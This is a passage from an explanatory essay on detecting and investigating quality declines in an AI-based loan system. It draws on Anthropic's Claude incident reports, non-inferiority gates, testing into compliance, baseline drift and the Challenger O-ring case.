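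Staff consult the change log only now, so that they don't base their search on the first change they see. They find that the vendor released a new version two days before the run. To confirm the cause, they run the old version on the same 200 files. If the bonus files recover, the release is very probably the cause. Sidhu and colleagues advise organisations to keep technical logs together with records of design changes, approvals and escalations, because investigators may need to find out whether a decision contributed to a failure.

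The head of credit models can now decide to return to the old version. That protects future applicants, but it does not help those the new version was already used to assess. If live applications resemble the reference files, a 7-point fall means 70 extra wrong decisions for each week the new version was in use. The bank should find the affected applications and decide them again. Drug makers must similarly extend an investigation to other batches that may share the fault, even if they have already rejected the first batch.

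Finally, the head records why the review began, what it found, whether the problem had occurred before, what the bank did and who approved it. The record should also list explanations staff rejected, or the next reviewer may spend a day on them again.

### When several changes overlap

This order works best when one change has one effect. Anthropic's reports of September 2025 and April 2026 on problems with its Claude models show what can happen when there are several. The dates are from those reports.

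| Report | Change or fault | Began | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Fix on 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| 2025 | A wrong setting put stray characters into answers | 25 August | Reversed on 2 September |
| 2025 | New code for choosing words exposed a fault in a compiler | 25 or 26 August | Reversed on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |
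| 2026 | Claude Code's default reasoning went from high to medium | 4 March | Reversed on 7 April |
| 2026 | A bug kept discarding earlier reasoning in some sessions | 26 March | Fixed on 10 April |
| 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April | Removed on 20 April |

In 2025, all three faults were active at once for about a week. They produced different symptoms on different platforms, so some users complained while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during the first fault had at least one request sent to the wrong server. On 29 August, complaints rose sharply after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, but staff did not immediately connect the two. A bank should therefore log routine changes as carefully as new versions.

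The third fault came from removing an old workaround. Engineers had added it in December 2024 because the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, which exposed a second fault that the workaround had hidden. Anthropic also reversed the new code for Sonnet 4, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault in that model. This was reasonable, because reversing a recent change often takes less work than proving that it did harm.

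Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March 2026, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from "normal variation in user feedback". The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Only the first two changes overlapped. From 7 to 10 April, the default reasoning was back to normal but the bug was still active, so anyone who tested a long session then could have concluded that restoring the default had achieved nothing.

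The company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments partly hid the bug in idle sessions from engineers. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of testing before release, and the 3% drop appeared only when engineers used a broader set of evaluations during the investigation.

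The lower reasoning level was a different kind of error. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results, and the company accepted them in return for faster answers. It reversed the decision when users said they preferred better answers. A more sensitive test would not have helped, because the company knew about the loss but misjudged how much it mattered.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating user reports. These controls mainly concerned its servers, but the 2026 problems came from the product built around the models. For that product, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the standing instructions, and to keep testing the effect of each line. It also said more staff would use the public version. Changes that might make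 answers worse would go through a soak period, running for a while before wider release, and would then reach users gradually. Neither report specifies how large a drop in quality would stop a release, so outsiders cannot tell how strict these controls are.

Users found some of the evidence that the tests had missed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, in which Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. She measured how the system worked as well as whether its answers were right. The bank could do the same by tracking the income amounts its language model extracts, which may change before many decisions do.

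InfoQ also relays a user's claim that the instructions to keep answers short remained after Anthropic said it had removed them. Whether or not the claim is correct, the bank should check that a reversal has taken effect by inspecting the version in use and rerunning the reference set.

Complaints should have their own trigger. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Rejected loan applicants rarely know why the system refused them, so the bank would probably receive fewer useful complaints than a software company does. It could ask its loan officers to report odd decisions instead.

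### Gates and margins

The instruction to keep answers short passed its gate because nobody detected a drop. A small or narrow test can easily miss one. The invented bank's gate, which requires two runs at 85% or higher, can too, since a version at the committee's 87% harm limit would pass it about 69% of the time.

A stronger gate requires proof that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. The number of cases it needs, with the baseline taken as known, is approximately

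n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p(1 − p)/δ²,

where p is the accuracy and δ is the margin. The value 1.645 limits the chance of approving a version that is worse by the full margin to 5%. The value 0.842 gives a version that is just as good as the old one an 80% chance of passing. At 90% accuracy with a 3-point margin, n is 6.18 × 0.09/0.0009, or about 620 cases. A 5-point margin needs about 220 cases, and a 1-point margin about 5,600.

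With only 200 files, a new version must score 91% to show that its accuracy is above 87%. A version exactly as good as the old one would reach that score about 37% of the time, so the gate would reject most such versions and the bank would come under pressure to weaken it. Rerunning the same files would not make up for having too few.

The bank can get the cases it needs by running both versions on live applications for a week and acting only on the old version's decisions. Suppose the versions disagree on 80 of 1,000 applications. On the other 920, both are right or both are wrong, so officers need to check only the 80, without knowing which version made which decision. If the new version is wrong on 47 and the old one on 33, the new version is 1.4 points worse in this sample. The standard error of the difference is √0.08/√1,000, or 0.9 points, so at 95% confidence the new version is at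 most 2.9 points worse, just within a 3-point margin.

This kind of gate puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the new version, much as the Basel yellow zone puts it on the bank. It also delays new versions, some of which will contain urgent repairs. If the old version has a serious security fault, the committee may sensibly accept weaker evidence for the new one, provided it restricts use until the full test is complete.

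### Rerunning until it passes

A bank can get a substandard version past any gate by repeating the test until it passes. Suppose a new version has a true accuracy of about 83.3%, so it falls below the 85% threshold in 70% of runs. If staff may run the test three times and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. With five attempts, the chance rises to 83%.

FDA inspectors found that some firms repeated a test until they got a passing result and then disregarded the failures without scientific justification. The agency calls this practice "testing into compliance". It wants firms to set the maximum number of retests in advance in a written procedure and not to change it in response to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last permitted retest, the firm must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

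Three repeats are harmless if the bank also fixes how to count them. An unchanged version falls below 85% in about 1% of runs.

| Rule for three runs | Chance that the bad version passes | Chance that an unchanged version passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pass | 66% | Almost 100% |
| At least two passes | 22% | Almost 100% |
| Three passes | 3% | 97% |

Requiring three passes excludes nearly all such bad versions and rarely delays a good one. It does not prove that a version is within a 3-point margin, because a version at 87% would pass all three runs about 57% of the time.

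The same error is harder to notice when staff change something trivial between attempts. A vendor that rewords one line after each failure can present every attempt as a new version with its own three runs. The bank should therefore record all attempts to pass a gate and show the committee the failures along with the final pass.

### Correcting too often

Staff can also cause harm by correcting a system that has not changed. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who popularised Shewhart's ideas, demonstrated this with a funnel and a marble. Georgantzas and Orsini report in *Tampering Dynamics* that Deming credited the idea to Lloyd Nelson, who also published the longer list of control chart rules. Someone repeatedly drops the marble through the funnel onto a sheet of paper with a target, and the marble rolls to a stop near the target. If the funnel stays above the target, the resting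 points form a stable cluster.

Under the experiment's second rule, the person moves the funnel after every drop to compensate for the last error. If the marble stops two centimetres to the right, the funnel moves two centimetres to the left. This seems sensible, but each error was due to chance and says nothing about the next one. If eₜ is the chance error on drop t, the marble now lands at

xₜ = eₜ − eₜ₋₁,

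because the funnel's position carries the previous error with the opposite sign. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the resting points is 2σ² instead of σ². Under another rule, the person places the funnel over the marble's last resting point, and the marble gradually wanders away from the target.

The Deming Institute applies the lesson to managers who adjust a process whenever a result falls outside its requirements. Suppose the invented bank has budgeted to approve 60% of its 1,000 weekly applications. With an unchanged system and similar applicants, the approval rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If staff leave the cut-off alone, the rate might be 62%, 59% and 61% over three weeks. If they change it each week to offset the previous week's deviation, the same chance errors give 62%, 57% and 62%. In the long run, the standard deviation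 rises to about 2.2 points, and the changing cut-off means that applicants with identical files get different answers in different weeks.

Smaller corrections add less variance. If staff cancel only a share k of each deviation, the variance is 2σ²/(2 − k), so correcting a fifth of each deviation raises the variance by about 11%. Such corrections can be worthwhile when the process average really is drifting. Georgantzas and Orsini note that John MacGregor used the funnel in 1990 to show the value of control in that case.

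The same holds for a sudden, lasting change. If the true approval rate shifts by 3 points, the average squared deviation from the budget is about 11.4 without correction (2.4 from chance and 9 from the shift). Correcting fully every week reduces it to 4.8 once the first correction has taken effect. A single, accurate correction after a review confirms the shift brings it back to 2.4.

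## How thresholds and baselines drift

A bank can also respond to a poor score by changing the threshold or the baseline instead of the system. Sometimes staff do this deliberately after too many false alarms, but often the baseline shifts without anyone deciding to change it.

### A baseline that follows the decline

Suppose the invented bank compares each weekly score with the average of the previous eight runs and sets its limit three standard deviations below that average. This rolling baseline saves staff from updating it by hand. Then the system starts to lose 0.25 points of accuracy a week.

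The eight earlier runs are 4.5 weeks old on average, so the baseline is expected to be 4.5 × 0.25, or about 1.1 points, above the newest score. The gap reaches that size after eight weeks and then stops growing. After a year the system has lost 13 points and is right only 77% of the time, yet the newest score is still only about 1.1 points below its baseline. In general, with an average of m runs and a loss of d points per run, the expected gap settles at

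d(m + 1)/2.

The limit is more than six points below the baseline, so there is roughly a 60% chance that the bank gets no alarm all year. If an alarm occurs, the next score will probably be back within the limits, and staff will take it for a false alarm. If the baseline were fixed at 90%, the bank would have a better than even chance of an alarm within 15 weeks, before the system had lost four points.

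A longer average, such as one over 52 runs, would help by widening the gap to 6.6 points, but the bank would need a year of runs to calculate the baseline and another year for the gap to reach that size.

### Small losses that add up

A rolling baseline hides a gradual decline, and an approval gate can do the same if staff compare each new version only with the one it replaces. For example, if the rule allows each update to lose 1.5 percentage points, ten updates can all pass and together take the system from 90% to 75%.

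The bank's non-inferiority gate, with a 3-point margin and 620 cases, would approve a version that is 1.5 points worse about a third of the time. A vendor that frequently releases new versions will get several of these through. The bank's original gate, which required two runs at 85% or higher, was worse at catching any single bad version, but its fixed floor would probably have stopped the decline before scores fell to 75%.

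Medical researchers call the same problem bio-creep. In a non-inferiority trial, a new drug may be slightly less effective than the current standard and still be approved. If each newly approved drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the small losses could add up until a drug that does nothing is approved. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated such series and found that bio-creep was rare unless the effect of the comparison drug changed from one trial to the next.

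That is reassuring for drugs, but less so for software. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater with software because a developer can change it quickly and easily, and can adapt each proposal to the results of the last. They simulated a medical classifier and measured its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved.

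In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures switching at each step. Each step was acceptable, but two steps together made both measures worse. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. The table gives the specificity of the version in use at the end, averaged over 50 repetitions. Sensitivity was almost the same.

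| Rule for a new version | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never replace the original | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every version approved so far | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the latest version allowed a loss of almost 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the original prevented that loss. In the second simulation, however, it let the system lose much of what it had gained, because a version could be far worse than its predecessor and still better than the original. The last rule did well in both simulations and also limited the expected number of bad approvals over any 15 periods.

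This protection slows down good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average specificity over the simulation was 75.3% under the strictest rule and 77.0% under the rule that looked only at the latest version. The strictest rule also failed badly when the ranking of the versions kept changing. Inferior versions looked better at certain moments, and the system ended at 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the version it started with. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their own error-limiting rules, including this one, cannot keep errors down indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest, as one solution, having experts do a full analysis every couple of years and leaving the updates in between to an automatic rule.

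### Limits widened after false alarms

Staff see every false alarm, but they usually do not see the changes their threshold missed, so the pressure on a threshold is mostly toward fewer alarms. Suppose the bank's staff, tired of false alarms, lower the threshold from 85% to 84%, and a year later to 83%.

| Trigger fires when the score is | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after accuracy falls to 87% |
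|---|---|---|
| Below 85% | 2 years | 6 weeks |
| Below 84% | 6.6 years | 11 weeks |
| Below 83% | 25 years | 24 weeks |

The two changes almost eliminate false alarms, but the bank takes four times as long to notice that its system has reached the harm limit. At 30 extra wrong decisions a week, about 560 more applicants receive a wrong decision during the longer wait.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations set limits in advance for false alarms and missed changes, and count both. They would let staff filter alerts, but only with rules that others can inspect and that never hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly.

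Widening a limit can still be right when a process has plenty of room before a change matters. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that engineers have recommended wider limits for such processes since the 1950s. A threshold of 83% would be sensible if the bank's committee could accept an accuracy of 75%, but the harm limit is 87%, so the bank has no such room. Anyone who proposes a wider limit should therefore have to show how much longer the bank would take to detect a harmful change with it.

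### A score that changes its meaning

The threshold and the baseline can stop working as intended even if their values stay the same, because what the score measures can change. This can happen when the grader changes, or when the reference set's relationship to the applicants or the system changes.

A reference set becomes less representative as applicants change. Suppose that each year another 5% of the bank's applicants earn money in ways that none of the 200 files shows, and the system is right about only 70% of them. After three years its accuracy on live applications is 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 70%, or 87%, which is the harm limit, but its weekly score on the 200 files is still 90%. If staff had kept measuring coverage, they would have seen it fall below the bank's 97% minimum in the first year.

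Reference files can also leak into training. Staff might send the vendor some of them, with the agreed answers, to illustrate a fault, and the vendor might train its next model on them. Suppose the new model therefore always gets 40 of the 200 files right. The score rises to 92%, well inside the limits. If the model's accuracy on everything else then falls to 87%, the score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 87%, or 89.6%, which barely reflects the decline.

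Tuning has a similar effect, even without a leak. Suppose a colleague tries 20 versions of the prompt on the reference set and keeps the one with the highest score. If all 20 are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the highest score will average about 92.6%. Some of that apparent gain will disappear in the next run. The rest may last on the reference set if the chosen wording happens to suit those files, but it won't extend to new applicants. Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by testing each version only on data collected after the developer proposed it.

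The bank could do something similar with a second set of 200 files that a separate team keeps hidden from the people who tune the system. Because chance affects which files are in each set, a single comparison between the two would be significant only if they differed by about 6 points. Staff would learn more by comparing the average difference over the eight weeks before the tuning with the average over the eight weeks after it, because a change of about 2 points would then be significant.

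When the bank has to replace an old reference set, it should run the system on both the old and new sets for several weeks. If the system scores 90% on the old files and 86% on the new ones during that time, the new files are harder. Without the overlap, nobody could tell whether the new files were harder or the system had got worse.

### The Challenger O-rings

A well-documented case of a limit that moved little by little is that of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers at NASA, the US space agency, had known for years that the gas was damaging these rings.

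In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how shuttle engineers came to accept damage to the O-rings. The shuttle returned from every mission with some fault, so a fault alone did not alarm them. When a flight with damaged rings was followed by one with little or no damage, they concluded that they had solved the problem. They attributed unusually bad damage to rare circumstances, and once damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as expected. Each decision to fly became a precedent for the next, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

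NASA also changed its formal limits. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, a second ring in the joint kept holding back the gas, and NASA waived the requirements for O-rings instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA's system for tracking faults had no record of such waivers. The system also covered only faults "outside the data base" of earlier ones. This worked much like a rolling baseline, since damage that had occurred before no longer counted as a deviation.

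Reviewers did not stop the process. NASA's formal review before each launch was open to all and meant to be adversarial, but the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for analysis. The internal safety office got its money and authority from the organisation it was checking and could not run its own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally.

The commission put more of the blame on individuals. It found that managers kept problems to themselves, tested too little and took growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time". Groupthink, the tendency of a close group to put harmony before criticism, was the dominant theory until Vaughan published her book on the launch decision in 1996, according to *Astronomy* magazine. Vaughan replies that secrecy cannot explain the accident, because everyone at the agency knew about the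 O-rings. She also rejects the idea that managers were knowingly gambling, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

Engineers warned about the low temperatures before the last launch, which doesn't fit her reading well, because it suggests the risk had not become normal to all of them. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers. Gradual acceptance therefore explains the years of flights with damaged rings better than it explains the final decision, in which the managers' power over the engineers also mattered.

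The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 supports Vaughan's account. NASA had moved or retired the managers responsible for the Challenger decision, yet it gradually came to accept foam strikes on the shuttle in much the same way. The board that investigated Columbia agreed with Vaughan about the causes of both accidents, but she worked on its staff and it used her earlier research, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. Because both cases ended in disaster, they cannot show how often organisations relax a limit without harm.

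### Whether to recalibrate

An organisation that never moves its baseline can end up with an alarm that never stops, even though NASA's experience seems to be a reason to keep baselines fixed. In Solozobov's Lending Club test, for example, the severity level stayed at its maximum for seven years. Suppose the invented bank knowingly accepts a version with 87.9% accuracy because it fixes a security fault. A CUSUM that still uses the old baseline of 90% will signal about every ten weeks, and staff will learn to ignore it.

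Sidhu and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating thresholds, baselines and triggers at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major events such as a model update or a significant data shift. This is meant to prevent alarm fatigue and keep monitoring accurate. They also want organisations to log and validate each recalibration. They cite no evidence for the schedule and have not tested it.

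Resetting the baseline on a schedule can hide a loss almost as well as a rolling baseline can. If the system loses 0.25 points a week and the bank resets its baseline every 13 weeks, each reset builds a 3.25-point loss into the new baseline. Even if the baseline is perfectly accurate at the start of every quarter, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that no score falls below the three-standard-deviation limit all year. Recalibrating after a model update is also risky, because the update may have caused the loss.

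Zwetsloot and colleagues agree that charts need regular maintenance. They suggest that more frequent false alarms could prompt it, and they advise staff to check the baseline against recent data that raised no alarm. If the process is slowly declining, those data will include the decline, but comparing the new estimates with the original ones, as they also recommend, can still reveal it. They don't specify how often to do this, which data to include or when to redesign a chart. People who know the process have to decide which changes to correct and which to build into the chart. For example, worn factory equipment can slowly shift the data, and an engineer who updates the limits without fixing the equipment is treating the wear as normal.

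The bank can avoid much of the conflict by keeping its noise limit separate from its harm limit. The noise limit should follow the system's current behaviour once somebody has explained and accepted a change, but a new version is no reason to move the harm limit. After the security repair, the noise limit would drop to about 81%, while the harm limit would stay at 87%. The committee would then know that the baseline was only 0.9 points above the harm limit.

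If nobody can explain why the score has shifted, staff should not recalibrate. An unexplained shift calls for a post-run review.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest protection is for staff to plot a permanent anchor beside the rolling baseline. The anchor records how the system performed when the committee approved it. The rolling baseline is useful for finding sudden changes and the anchor for finding slow ones. As the second simulation by Feng and colleagues showed, an anchor does not protect later improvements. If the system improves to 94%, the bank should add a second anchor at that level, based on several runs because the single best score is partly luck.

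A cumulative loss limit sets how far a system may fall below the anchor in total. The invented bank can tolerate a total loss of 3 points, from 90% to 87%. The security repair used 2.1 of those points, so later versions may lose only 0.9 more unless one proves to be better. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals need separate limits, or a vendor could keep trading one for the other, as in the first simulation.

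The bank should measure the total loss by comparing the newest version directly with the original, rather than by adding up the losses estimated at each update. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points, the sum of ten has a standard error of about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the whole allowance. If the newest version and the original disagree on 150 of 1,000 applications, the direct comparison has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Since vendors withdraw old models, the bank should store the original version's decisions with the applications so that it can run later versions on the same cases.

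Expiry dates can stop exceptions from becoming permanent. The bank could have every relaxed threshold return automatically to its earlier value after six months unless the committee renews it. A similar rule would have forced NASA to keep revisiting its original requirements for the O-rings. But NASA's formal reviews approved flight after flight, so a renewal date achieves little if reviewers only confirm the last decision. They should see the original limit and new evidence each time.

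The value of approval by someone outside the team depends on that person's authority and independence. After Challenger, NASA created a central safety office but did not give it the direct authority the commission had asked for, and local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. The board that investigated Columbia wanted a technical authority with separate funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs. At the bank, whoever approves a new threshold should not answer to the head of lending, and should be able to run the system on the reference set without asking the team that operates it.

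Staff can test a proposed threshold on past runs before they adopt it. In the invented record, the system matched 166 files in week nine, or 83%, and the review found a real fault. A trigger set to fire only below 83% would not have fired that week, which is by itself a good reason to reject the lower threshold. Passing the test would be much weaker evidence in favor of a threshold, because the bank has confirmed only one fault and its records do not identify changes that nobody noticed.

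Planted faults partly fill that gap. Someone outside the team secretly gives the monitoring staff results from a copy of the system with a known defect, then checks whether the alarm sounds and the head of credit models opens a review within two days. The test uses no live applications, and staff later remove the planted run from the record so it does not affect the baseline.

A large fault, such as a score of 75%, tests whether the alarm and the people behind it work at all, and a single miss shows a problem. Small faults test the alarm's sensitivity and need to be repeated. A system with an accuracy of 85% falls below the 85% threshold in only about 45% of runs, so one missed fault of that size means little. Even an alarm that catches ten large faults in a row may still miss up to 26% of them. The bank should repeat the test after every change to the thresholds and vary the faults, because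 an alarm that catches misread bonuses may still miss an error that affects only a few applicants.
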